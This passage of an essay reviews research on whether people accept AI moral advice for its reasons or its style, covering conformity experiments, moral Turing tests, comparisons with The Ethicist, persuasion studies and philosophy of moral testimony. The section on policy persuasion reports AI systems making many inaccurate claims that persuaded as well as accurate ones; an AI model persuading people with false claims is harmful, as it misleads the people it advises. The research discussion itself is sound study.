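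The AI was really a set of recordings in a robotic voice, which an assistant played. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the actors or the AI gave answers that the researchers expected most participants to reject. The justifications referred to ideas such as minimising harm or the doctrine of double effect.

The researchers measured conformity as the average distance between participants' ratings and a set of reference answers, so a lower score meant more conformity. The average was 1.56 for the AI without reasons, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.12 for the human majority. The two AI groups differed by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, which the researchers put at 0.80 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual conventions. The AI with reasons and the human majority did not differ reliably.

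According to Venerina and colleagues, adding reasons made people agree with the AI considerably more, but their description of the measure casts some doubt on this. They say they derived the reference answers from the control group and scripted the AI to contradict that group. If the reference answers were simply the control group's, a low score would mean that people had stuck to the usual answer and resisted the AI, and the effect of reasons would run in the opposite direction. The researchers may have reversed the control group's answers to get the AI's position, but they don't explain this step.

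They are also inconsistent about which side the AI took. They describe its answers as deontological in their method, but suggest in their discussion of the results that it moved people towards utilitarian decisions. Their follow-up interviews fit their own interpretation of the scores better. Participants who had heard only the AI's answers called it soulless or said that its developers hadn't finished training it. Some who had heard its reasons described it as a guide that had made the issue clearer. Reasons therefore probably did increase agreement, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

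The result need not conflict with the idea of "good enough" advice. People may not be suspicious of a single recommendation without reasons, but a robotic voice that gives one objectionable answer after another without explanation could easily sound broken. A sentence about double effect might be enough to make the same answers seem thought through.

Venerina and colleagues believe that people who heard the reasons really changed their moral judgments. They point out that participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the group that heard the AI's reasons, 2.6% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 56% in the group with human actors. This is good evidence that people weren't agreeing with the AI just out of politeness. It doesn't rule out sincere deference, though, because someone who sincerely defers to the AI will also write down the answer they gave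 aloud.

Some of the interviews suggest that participants deferred to the AI. One participant said that the AI had the fundamental principles built into it, and agreed that it knew more about morality than they did. Another assumed that someone had uploaded all the moral norms. These people may have taken the AI's reasons as a sign of competence. Adding reasons to a recommendation can therefore increase agreement even if nobody follows the argument.

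People notice an AI's reasons, at least when they compare several replies. For *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured 121 people's values with a questionnaire and used GPT-5.5 to write them advice on eight everyday dilemmas. Participants chose which of three advisers they would consult. They most often chose the one that argued from their own values for the option those values seemed to count against (40% of choices). They chose the adviser that recommended their favoured option for the same values 31% of the time, and the one that recommended it for other reasons 29% of the time. The study didn't include an adviser that differed from participants on both the decision and the reasons, so it can't show whether people who get unwelcome advice prefer it to come with reasons they share. Choosing an adviser also doesn't mean accepting its verdict.

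Evaluators could check whether people are following an argument or just impressed by it by giving some dissenters reasons that sound respectable but don't support the verdict. The reply to Ruth might say that the seller acted wrongly because honest dealing is the foundation of every market. That doesn't explain why keeping quiet about a hidden fault is worse than keeping quiet about a visible dent. If this reply persuaded as many dissenters as the point about the warm afternoon, the evaluators would have little reason to credit the model's argument with changing people's minds. The reasons in the AdviceAI experiment were too absurd to provide this comparison, and a model that argues badly for a moral verdict is much more likely to give a reason like the market one than an absurd one.

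## Do people rate a model's moral reasoning highly for its content or its style?

Ruth might well find the reply about honest dealing and markets wise, even though it doesn't support the verdict on this seller. In several experiments, people rated moral reasoning from OpenAI's GPT models at least as highly as reasoning from humans when they didn't know who had written it. Some researchers treat these ratings as a sign of moral expertise. But readers may also have been responding to length, vocabulary and polish, and people can rate reasoning highly without changing their minds.

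### The comparative Moral Turing Test

These experiments go back to a proposal that the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser made in 2000. In Alan Turing's test, a computer passes if a judge who questions both it and a human can't tell which is which. Allen, Varner and Zinser considered limiting the conversation to morality, so that people could test a machine without first settling which ethical theory is correct. They also considered showing the judge descriptions of what a human and a machine had done in morally significant situations, with all clues to their identity removed.

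In either version, a machine could fail because it always behaves better than people do, which might let the judge recognise it. The three philosophers therefore suggested a comparative Moral Turing Test, in which the judge says whether the machine or the human is less moral, if either is. The machine passes if the judge doesn't rank it below the human.

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that moral Turing tests examine how well a machine talks about morality, and someone can talk well about helping others without ever helping anyone. The objection is serious if the aim is to decide whether a machine is a moral agent. It matters less for the endorsement test, which covers only verdicts and the reasons for them.

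The comparative test is limited as a guide to the endorsement test in a different way, because a judge can prefer one of two texts without accepting what it says, as a teacher does when marking one bad essay above another. If both texts reach a verdict the judge already holds, the judge can also prefer one without changing their mind.

### GPT-4 against undergraduates

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) reported what they believed was the first systematic experiment of this kind. They asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain why ten acts were or were not wrong. Some acts, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, broke moral rules, and others, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, broke social conventions. Trained raters chose the best student answer for each act. GPT-4 answered the same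 questions, and the researchers kept its first answer to each.

They then showed 286 American adults the ten pairs of answers side by side, without mentioning that a computer had written half of the answers. Only seven people (2.5%) guessed that any author was not human. Readers compared each pair on ten questions, such as which answer they agreed with more, and could choose either answer or state no preference.

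The researchers reported these preferences as scores instead of percentages. The table shows GPT-4's average lead, the number of pairs in which a reader chose GPT-4 minus the number in which the reader chose the student.

| Question | GPT-4's average lead over ten pairs |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 |
| More rational | 2.40 |
| Agree with more | 2.10 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 |
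| Fairer | 1.12 |
| Better person | 1.08 |
| More compassionate | 0.10 (no reliable difference) |

A reader who agreed more with GPT-4 on six pairs and with the student on four would give GPT-4 a lead of 2, close to the average of 2.10. GPT-4 clearly won, but by less than a reader might expect from the word "superior" in the paper's abstract. Its lead for virtue and fairness was less than half its lead for intelligence.

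The researchers next told readers that a computer had written one text in each pair, then asked them to pick it out. Between 58% and 82% of readers chose correctly, depending on the pair, and 80% were right on more than half of the pairs.

The students' answers were not a very demanding comparison, even after the raters had picked the best ones. The experiment also couldn't detect whether the texts changed readers' minds, because readers didn't give their own verdicts beforehand. Most people presumably think armed robbery is wrong, and that was the verdict in both texts about the robbery.

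### Was it the wording?

The student said the robber was wrong because he hurt an innocent man and took a hard-working person's money to feed an addiction. GPT-4 wrote that he used force and intimidation, violated the man's right to safety and personal autonomy, and perpetuated a cycle of addiction and harm. Both say he harmed an innocent person for drugs. GPT-4 adds the idea of a right, but much of the remaining difference is in vocabulary.

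GPT-4's texts were also longer, averaging 405 characters to the students' 324, although it had been told to keep its answers short. When the researchers asked readers how the computer's texts differed from the human ones, 70% mentioned word choice, 70% length, 48% how rational the explanation was, and 40% the variety of reasons. These answers are only suggestive, because readers gave them after learning that a computer was involved, and they were describing differences between the texts, not explaining their earlier preferences.

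A reply in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes GPT-4's apparent superiority to stylistic language. Aharoni and colleagues had partly anticipated this in their original paper, where they acknowledged that style and content may be hard to separate because people use word choice to judge what a text means and how good it is. They recommended repeating the experiment with texts of more equal length, or even with illustrations instead of words.

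A more direct test would be to rewrite the students' reasons in GPT-4's style and GPT-4's reasons in the students' style, without adding or removing any. Suppose readers prefer GPT-4's original texts to the students' 60% of the time. If they still prefer the texts in GPT-4's style 60% of the time after the swap, style explains the preference. If they prefer them 40% of the time, the reasons explain it, and if the figure is close to 50%, style and reasons contribute about equally.

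A preference for style isn't necessarily shallow. If a clumsy reply buried the point about the warm afternoon in the middle of a long sentence, Ruth could miss it, and better prose would help her understand. But the same prose might also make a weak reason look better than it is.

### Competing with The Ethicist

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's moral advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a New York University philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. His advice is a harder standard to match than a first-year student's.

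The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes an early version of the work. Nine hundred people rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. In another study by the same team, 501 Americans rated moral explanations from the older GPT-3.5-turbo slightly above those of other participants.

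GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah did. The researchers thought this could explain some, but not all, of its advantage. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus advised some skepticism toward studies of AI's ethical ability, given how difficult the column's questions are.

Researchers at the Wharton School had made a similar comparison with GPT-4 in the autumn of 2023. Terwiesch and Meincke first reported it in a working paper, *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (2023). The journal version, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch's *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026), adds a second experiment.

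Their comparison improved on the others in two ways. They used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have learned Appiah's answers in training. They point out that GPT-4o may have been trained on some of the columns in Dillion and colleagues' study. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of style, to keep differences in writing from deciding the result.

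Three groups chose between the two pieces of advice without knowing who wrote each one. The ranges in the table are approximate margins of error, converted from the published odds.

| Who chose | Preferred GPT-4's advice | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 59.6% | 53–67% |
| MBA students | 51.3% | 43–60% |
| Ethics experts | 55.5% | 34–75% |

Only the online participants clearly preferred GPT-4. The expert panel consisted of academics and clergy. Only 11 of them chose between the two sources, and their range easily includes the lay figure, so the result does not show that experts are harder to impress. All the groups also rated the usefulness of single pieces of advice, and none rated one source reliably higher than the other.

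The online participants' preference is some evidence that GPT-4's appeal doesn't depend entirely on a distinctive style. But one sample reply isn't enough to make two authors write equally well, and Meincke and colleagues say their participants were still judging the substance and the writing together. The participants' choices also don't show how often Appiah and GPT-4 gave different verdicts.

### The same advice with a different byline

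The second experiment asked 642 people about the same dilemmas. When people saw only a dilemma, they preferred the idea of advice from an AI 27.4% of the time. Others read both pieces of advice with the authors named and chose the AI's 46.8% of the time. With the authors hidden, the figure was 53.7%.

The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is hard to interpret because the question also changed. The researchers asked people who saw no advice whom they would like to hear from, but asked everyone else which advice was more useful. People can expect to prefer a human adviser and still find a particular AI reply more useful.

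The effect of naming the author is clearer, since both groups answered the same question about the same texts. Knowing the author reduced the AI's share by about 7 percentage points. On a seven-point scale, people also rated Appiah's advice about 0.3 points above GPT-4's when they knew who had written it, but no higher when they didn't. The ratings therefore can't depend on the reasons alone.

An argument's stated author may affect people's ratings of it more than it affects their views, since labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment.

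In four of the 20 dilemmas, people who saw GPT-4's advice were less likely to choose GPT-4 than people who saw only the dilemma. Looking back at these cases, which included moving someone's unattended beach gear, the researchers noticed that Appiah had said clearly what to do while GPT-4 had been more abstract. They also thought these dilemmas were less emotional than the others. This is only an observation about four cases, but it suggests that general moral language is less appealing when people want a definite answer.

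### Harder sentences and more moral words

To find out what makes arguments persuasive, researchers need to measure changes of view as well as ratings. Anthropic measured such changes in an experiment with its model Claude 3 Opus. People rated their agreement with a claim, read an argument for it of about 250 words, and then rated their agreement again. Claude's arguments were about as persuasive as human-written ones.

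Carrasco-Farré (2024), in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, compared the language of the two sets of arguments. One measure was the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

Grade = 0.39 × (average words per sentence) + 11.8 × (average syllables per word) − 15.59

Claude's arguments had an average grade level of 13.26, compared with 12.16 for the human ones, a gap equivalent to almost three extra words per sentence. A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word has a grade level of about 12.3. Claude also used a more varied vocabulary. Its arguments contained an average of 12.1 words with moral associations, compared with 9.9 in the human ones. "Suffering" and "dignity" were much more common in Claude's arguments, and "love" and "country" in the human ones. The overall emotional tone of the two sets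 was almost identical.

The evidence for these differences is a little weaker than it looks. Every word count that Carrasco-Farré gives is a multiple of three, which suggests that the analysis counted each argument three times, once for each person who read it. If so, the margins of error should be about 1.7 times as wide, though the main differences would still hold.

The comparison doesn't show which features changed people's minds, and Carrasco-Farré doesn't say it does. If Claude used more moral language but was no more persuasive, the extra moral language may have had little effect, or Claude's harder sentences may have cancelled out the benefit. Researchers could learn more by checking whether Claude's arguments with more moral language were more persuasive than those with less. Moral language may make advice sound better, as it may have done for GPT-4o, without changing many people's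 minds.

### Thirty-seven claims in one conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments offer better evidence on what changes people's minds. They found that AI could out-persuade debaters and canvassers. The experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 with models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In three of the four, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

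The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it made only about 12 claims and moved people 4.2 percentage points less. People's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned from it each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7.

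Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much people changed their views, and it was a better predictor than the number of words. Confident wording did not explain the AI's advantage, since the AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans. So something in the content seems to have made a difference in these conversations.

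Whether that content was true may not have mattered much. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of view. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

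The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims (about 4.6 per conversation instead of 3) but were not significantly more persuasive. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was only as persuasive as they were. The 89% figure also comes from comparing group averages, which usually makes a pattern look stronger than it is among individuals.

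One result resembles the score in an endorsement test. Among people who opposed the policy at first, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of humans. These rates are high, but the debaters had chosen the proposals they expected to argue for most persuasively, and nobody argued for the opposite side. The same AI might have persuaded just as many supporters to oppose the policy.

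Most of the effect had also faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically undetectable. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't find a steeper decline for the AI, though they had reason to expect one, because its long, rapid messages left less time for objections and psychologists often expect views adopted without much thought to fade faster. Whether the persuader was an AI or a human, few of the changed views were the kind of stable judgment that Rawls wanted.

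### Ratings that follow persuasion

In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional canvassers. The researchers had told Claude to use one strategy, giving concrete facts about what donations achieve.

Afterwards, people rated their partner on seven persuasive strategies, and Claude scored higher on all of them. Its largest lead was in helping people plan how to act on their intentions, which was not the strategy it had been told to use. Claude may have used other strategies without being asked, but Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the high ratings partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

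If that is right, a good rating may result from persuasion rather than explain it, as Krügel and colleagues suspected of the plausibility ratings in their experiment. If Ruth praised the argument after changing her verdict, her rating would add very little to what the evaluators already knew from the change.

### Does a better argument need more reasons?

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim may persuade people a little more, a longer list may be more likely to include the point that matters to a particular listener, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

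These explanations would have different implications for the endorsement test. Imagine that the model gives Ruth twelve reasons why the seller acted wrongly, and the eleventh is that a drive on a warm afternoon could not have revealed the fault. If that reason changes her mind, the long list has helped her find something she had missed. But she might lose track by the fifth reason and decide that a verdict with so many reasons behind it must be right. She would then be relying on a peripheral cue, the number of reasons, but the evaluators would record the same change of mind.

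A model could easily write twelve reasons for the seller as well, such as the age of the car, the buyer's freedom to ask questions, the low cost of an inspection and the customs of private sales. If the number of reasons persuades people, it will persuade them of either verdict unless they can tell the good reasons from the padding. In the policy experiments, people could barely tell true claims from false ones, and telling relevant moral reasons from irrelevant ones is probably no easier.

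Those results may apply less well to ethics. A debate about immigration or taxes can involve dozens of facts that the listener has never heard, while the facts of the car sale fit into a few sentences. Wolff found that longer moral advice was not reliably more persuasive, which also suggests that quantity matters less in ethics. The strength of a moral argument often depends on a single consideration, which can be harder to notice among eleven weaker ones. People might rate a one-sentence reply about the warm afternoon poorly for thoughtfulness, even though it would contain Ruth's best reason for changing her mind.

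## How can understanding a reason be told apart from taking the model's word for it?

Ruth's second verdict is the same whether she understood the point about the warm afternoon or just trusted the model because it said so much. Evaluators could learn more by giving her tasks that are difficult for anyone who hasn't understood the reason. Philosophers who write about moral testimony (telling someone that an act is right or wrong) have described fairly precisely what a person who understands the reason can do.

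### Six abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, treats moral understanding as a set of abilities. Let p be a moral verdict, such as that the seller acted wrongly, and let q be the reason it is true. A person understands why p if they judge that p, judge that q is the reason, and in the right circumstances can do six things:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why p
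2. explain why p in their own words
3. conclude that p, or that probably p, from q
4. draw a similar conclusion, p′, from a similar reason, q′
5. give q as the explanation when told that p
6. give q′ as the explanation when told that p′

People can have the first ability without the fourth. Hills retells Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. When women explain why they call a man sexist, Peter can sometimes see their point, but he can't work out whether the word applies to the next subtle case. If Ruth is like Peter, she could agree with every step of the reply about the gearbox and still not know what to say about the noisy flat.

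Hills therefore sees understanding as more like a skill than a piece of information. Ruth could learn from someone reliable that the seller acted wrongly, but she would have to develop the six abilities through practice, and one reply is probably only a start.

Hills also holds that nobody can understand why a claim is true if the claim is false. So, strictly speaking, evaluators can't establish that Ruth has moral understanding until they know the seller acted wrongly, which they were hoping to learn from the test. They can only observe whether she has grasped the model's reason and uses it. People can grasp a bad reason, such as the one about making people angry, well enough to explain it clearly and apply it consistently.

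### Is there anything wrong with deferring?

Hills argues against deferring to "pure" moral testimony, a verdict that comes without reasons. People who trust it base their judgment entirely on someone else's. The model gives Ruth reasons, but if she ignores them and accepts the verdict, she is treating the reply as pure testimony.

One practical drawback is that she will be no better at judging the next case. Hills also thinks that an action has moral worth only if the person does the right thing for the right reasons. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a third who does it only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but he isn't responding to whatever makes cheating customers wrong.

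Other philosophers dispute this. Julia Markovits argues that acting on moral testimony can have moral worth, just as a patient who takes a medicine on a doctor's advice has a good reason to take it. Hills herself allows many exceptions. Children may defer, and so may adults like Peter who have good grounds to distrust their own judgment. In her view, deferring is sometimes acceptable but usually falls short of an ideal.

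*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* sets out Sarah McGrath's puzzle about why moral deference seems odd. Nobody objects if someone believes that Tartu is in Estonia because a geography expert told them so, but it seems suspicious to believe that eating meat is permissible only because a moral expert said so. Yet if there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, some people should be better at finding them, and deferring to those people should be "no more peculiar than deference about scientific matters or geography". So either there are no such facts, or something else must explain the suspicion.

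McGrath limits the puzzle to people who know the same non-moral facts and can think equally clearly. A teacher who is annoyed with a disruptive student can sensibly ask a colleague to suggest a fair grade for the student's paper. Similarly, if the model tells Ruth that this kind of gearbox fault disappears in warm weather, she can take its word for that and still do the moral reasoning herself.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains why moral deference seems suspicious without denying that there are moral facts. On this account, it seems suspicious because it usually means deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to answer than we are. In the endorsement test, nobody yet knows whether the model is better placed to answer than Ruth.

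In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that, other things being equal, people must minimise their risk of acting wrongly, and that this sometimes requires them to defer to a moral expert. Suppose Ruth is right about 70% of cases like this one and her adviser is right about 90%. If she insists on her own judgment, she will be wrong three times as often as she would be if she deferred. Enoch thinks deference still feels odd because moral judgments are often tied to emotions about the particular thing that is wrong. Ruth might feel sorry for the buyer, while someone who defers may care only about avoiding wrongdoing, whatever it turns out to be.

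Enoch's argument gives Ruth a good reason to defer only if she already has grounds to think the adviser is more reliable than she is. The argument doesn't settle whether passing a stronger version of the endorsement test could supply those grounds.

### When the reason and the source both count

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, distinguish deference from "inspiration". If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she believes him, she has deferred. If he points at the window and she sees the rain, he has inspired her to find out for herself. Sonja would have less reason to hold the first belief, but not the second, if Rahij turned out to be unreliable. He can also inspire her without knowing what he is talking about. In another example, he jokes that Sonja has messed up her statistics, and she thinks back over her draft and finds a real mistake. Ruth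 could learn something about the car sale from a model in the same way, even if it had no moral expertise.

In practice people often do a bit of both. Suppose Ruth starts out 30% confident that the seller acted wrongly, and calls an act wrong once her confidence passes 50%. The point about the warm afternoon doubles her odds, and so does learning that the model judged the act wrong. Either one alone raises her odds from 3:7 to 6:7, or 46%, and both together raise them to 12:7, or 63%. Neither the reason nor the model's word would have changed her verdict by itself.

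This is partial deference, and it complicates the comparison between a full reply and a bare verdict. Ruth would switch after the full reply but not after the bare verdict, so the evaluators would credit the reason with changing her mind. She would indeed need the reason, but she would also need to trust the model. The AdviceAI experiments by Landes, Francis and Everett suggested another mixture, in which people take the model's word once they have checked its reply for obvious faults and found none.

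Partial deference is not always a failing. Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue that deliberating well with other people can require "limited moral deference", and that someone who trusts their own judgment too much to defer can derail the discussion. Evaluators should therefore expect many thoughtful people to fall between pure deference and full understanding, and should measure how much each verdict depends on the source.

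### Five measurements

The abilities Hills describes suggest several follow-up questions that the evaluators could ask Ruth after her second verdict, once they have taken away the model's reply.

| What the evaluators ask | If Ruth is deferring | If Ruth understands the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Why was the seller wrong? Explain in your own words. | She says it was dishonest, or repeats a phrase from the reply. | She says the buyer couldn't have found the fault on a warm day, and the seller knew it. |
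| A recruiter knows that the office will soon move to another city. He hires someone who is about to buy a house nearby, and doesn't mention the move. Is that wrong? | She guesses, or wants to know what the model thinks. | She says yes, because the new employee is relying on a mistake he couldn't have discovered. |
| Suppose the seller bought the car in May and had never driven it in the cold. Was he still wrong to say nothing? | She says yes, because the car has the same fault. | She says no, because he didn't know about it. |
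| The buyer could have asked whether the car had any faults. Isn't it his own responsibility? | She gives way, or says the model must have thought of that. | She says that a smooth drive gave him no reason to ask about cold mornings. |
| A coin toss decided which verdict the model would defend. What do you think now? | She returns to her first verdict, or no longer knows. | She still thinks he was wrong, because the warm afternoon hid the fault whatever the coin said. |

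Real answers would be less clear-cut, and each question can mislead evaluators. When scoring Ruth's explanation, they should check whether she mentions that the buyer could not find the fault. If they score how well she writes, they will measure writing skill instead of understanding.

The recruiter question needs a comparison group, since Ruth might have condemned him before she read about the gearbox. If 60% of dissenters who haven't seen the reply say the recruiter acted wrongly, and 75% of those who have seen it do, then the reply raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points. Most of the dissenters who answered correctly after seeing it would have done so anyway.

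Ruth could also answer the recruiter question correctly by using a crude rule such as "always disclose everything". The question about the seller who bought the car in May is meant to detect this, because the rule gives the wrong answer there. But someone who answers at random still has a 1 in 4 chance of getting both questions right. Using four new cases, two in which the reason applies and two in which it doesn't, lowers that chance to 1 in 16.

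Responses to counterarguments are harder to score. If Ruth changes her verdict after hearing an objection, she may not have understood the reason, or she may have understood it and found the objection to be a good one. Someone who defers to the model might also defer to whoever raises the objection. It would be fairer to score whether her answer addresses the objection than whether she keeps her verdict.

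The coin toss must be real, because otherwise the evaluators would be lying to Ruth about where the advice came from. In a two-sided control, they can easily use a real toss to decide which verdict the model defends to each person. They also need some converts to answer again without hearing about the coin. If 90% of those converts keep their new verdict, compared with 60% of those who hear about the coin, then roughly 30% of converts had been relying on the model's word.

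That 30% would include people who had partly deferred to the model. Ruth's confidence would fall from 63% to 46% when she learned about the coin, and she would go back to saying that the seller did nothing wrong, though she would still see the point about the warm afternoon. But someone who had simply deferred might keep the verdict to avoid changing their mind twice.

The first four questions test what Ruth can do with the reason, and the fifth tests what her verdict depends on. She could answer the first four well and still hold the verdict mainly because the model gave it.

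### Defending answers they never gave

Explanation is the easiest of the five to collect, but a fluent explanation is easy to mistake for understanding. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) showed that people can readily explain moral positions they never took. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to combat crime and terrorism.

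The questionnaire used a magic trick to reverse some statements after participants had rated them. The researchers had lightly glued a slip of paper with the original statements to the first page. When participants turned that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and uncovered statements with the opposite meaning, but the ratings stayed in place. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted to.

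The researchers then asked participants to read three of their answers aloud and explain them, but had reversed two of the three. For a little over half of the reversals, participants didn't notice at the time or say afterwards that anything had seemed wrong. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer.

People missed reversals even of answers far from the middle of the scale. The reversals they missed had moved their position by an average of 4.4 points, and they missed almost a third of the reversals of answers at the very ends. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at catching the reversals.

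Three raters then read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. Of the participants, 53% had argued for the opposite of their original view in at least one case, clearly enough that all three raters agreed on which view they were defending. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) say in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that researchers have replicated this effect, known as choice blindness, across various domains.

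The Swedish study involved no AI or persuasive message, but its result is a problem for anyone who relies on explanations to test understanding. If the evaluators remind Ruth that she now thinks the seller acted wrongly and ask her why, she may come up with a good answer on the spot, whatever changed her mind. The study's setting may have encouraged this, because experimenters read each answer back as a question ("so you do agree that...") and most adults have heard arguments on both sides of questions like government surveillance.

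Evaluators could check for this by showing some dissenters only the model's verdict and asking those who switch to explain it. If raters can't tell these explanations from those of people who read the full reply, the explanations reveal very little about whether the model's reasons led people to switch. The gearbox case suits this test better than the surveillance case, because people who hadn't noticed that the warm afternoon hid the fault would probably leave that detail out of their explanation.

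### Verdicts without reasons

People can also hold a firm moral verdict without being able to explain it. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes an unpublished experiment on this, in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues gave 30 University of Virginia undergraduates three stories. The researchers expected the students to reason about one, in which a man has to steal to save the life of someone he loves. The other two, about incest and cannibalism, were meant to provoke immediate condemnation. The researchers also invited the students to drink juice that had contained a sterilised cockroach and to sign away their souls after death.

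In the best-known story, Julie and Mark, adult siblings, have sex once, use two forms of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most people say this was wrong. According to *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, the experimenter rebutted each reason people gave. If they mentioned the risk of deformed children, the experimenter pointed to the contraception. Eventually people ran out of reasons, which Haidt called "moral dumbfounding". He took it as a sign that moral judgments come from intuition, and that reasoning may never have produced them.

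Edward Royzman and colleagues challenged this conclusion. They offered people possible reasons for condemning the siblings, such as potential harm, and many people endorsed them. Once the researchers excluded those people, dumbfounding almost disappeared. People also probably don't believe the story is as harmless as its author intended. Someone who still thinks the siblings risked hurting each other has a reason to condemn them, even if the experimenter has declared it invalid.

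Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied that endorsing a reason from a list doesn't mean the judgment was based on it, and they found dumbfounding again with stricter criteria. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested for dumbfounding outside the West. Participants judged several stories, read three counterarguments to each, and then chose between saying that nothing was wrong, that it was wrong and they could give a reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. Only the last answer counted as dumbfounding.

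About half of the 42 Chinese and 181 Indian participants who judged four stories said at least once that an act was wrong but they couldn't say why. For any single story, the rate was between 9% and 38% across all the samples, including one mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. People gave this answer about more than taboos, and between 19% and 26% gave it about pushing someone off a bridge to save five people.

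The counterarguments changed few minds. Before reading them, 80% of the Indian participants condemned a laboratory assistant for eating meat from a cadaver, and 80% did so afterwards.

Because of dumbfounding, evaluators can't treat a poor explanation as proof of deference. Ruth may see what is wrong with the sale but be unable to explain it. Paulina Sliwa makes a related objection to Hills in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, arguing that a list of abilities to give and follow explanations leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. Someone who once bought a car with a hidden fault may understand the wrong better than a person who can explain it neatly. The evaluators could also ask Ruth to explain her first verdict before she reads the reply. If she couldn't explain that one either, her failure to explain the second is weak evidence that she deferred.

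### What experiments on AI advice have measured

Correct verdicts on new cases are harder to fake than an explanation, but the main experiments on AI moral advice barely used new cases. Krügel and colleagues, Tamura and colleagues, and Landes, Francis and Everett asked for moral verdicts only on the dilemmas that the advice had addressed. Lyu and colleagues came closer, since their deontological chatbot also influenced people's views on policies. However, they measured how much people agreed with each policy, not whether people could tell where the chatbot's reasons applied. Someone who had picked up only a general reluctance to cause harm could have given the same ratings.

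The reversals in Tamura's experiment would have been much more informative if the researchers had asked a couple of extra questions. They could have asked the people who came to approve of pushing the stranger about a surgeon who can save five patients by killing a healthy visitor for his organs. Anyone who switched because they accepted that saving five lives outweighs killing one person should then either approve of killing the visitor or be able to say how the two cases differ.

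## What does acceptance show when the argument is fitted to the listener's values?

Asking people about a new case, such as the surgeon, works best when everyone who accepted the verdict had read the same reason for it. A model that knows something about its listeners could instead give each one a different reason, based on values that person already holds. Arguing this way is called moral reframing, and psychologists tested it on political questions years before chatbots could write the arguments.

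Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, noticed that Americans who defend the environment mostly talk about harm. They used the categories of moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In surveys, American liberals put more weight than conservatives on care and fairness, and less on the other three.

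In one experiment, 308 people each read one of three randomly assigned texts. One described the destruction of nature and urged people to protect it, with pictures of tree stumps and a barren reef. Another described contamination and urged people to clean it up, with pictures of a forest full of garbage and someone drinking dirty water. The third was a history of neckties. Conservatives who read about contamination scored 0.60 points higher on a measure of pro-environmental attitudes than those who read about destruction, and 0.39 points higher than those who read about neckties. Among people who read about contamination, conservatives and liberals no longer differed reliably in these attitudes.

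The label "conservative" is an overstatement here, because the figures are estimates for someone one standard deviation to the right of the average participant. That person would score about 4.4 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), just above the midpoint of 4.

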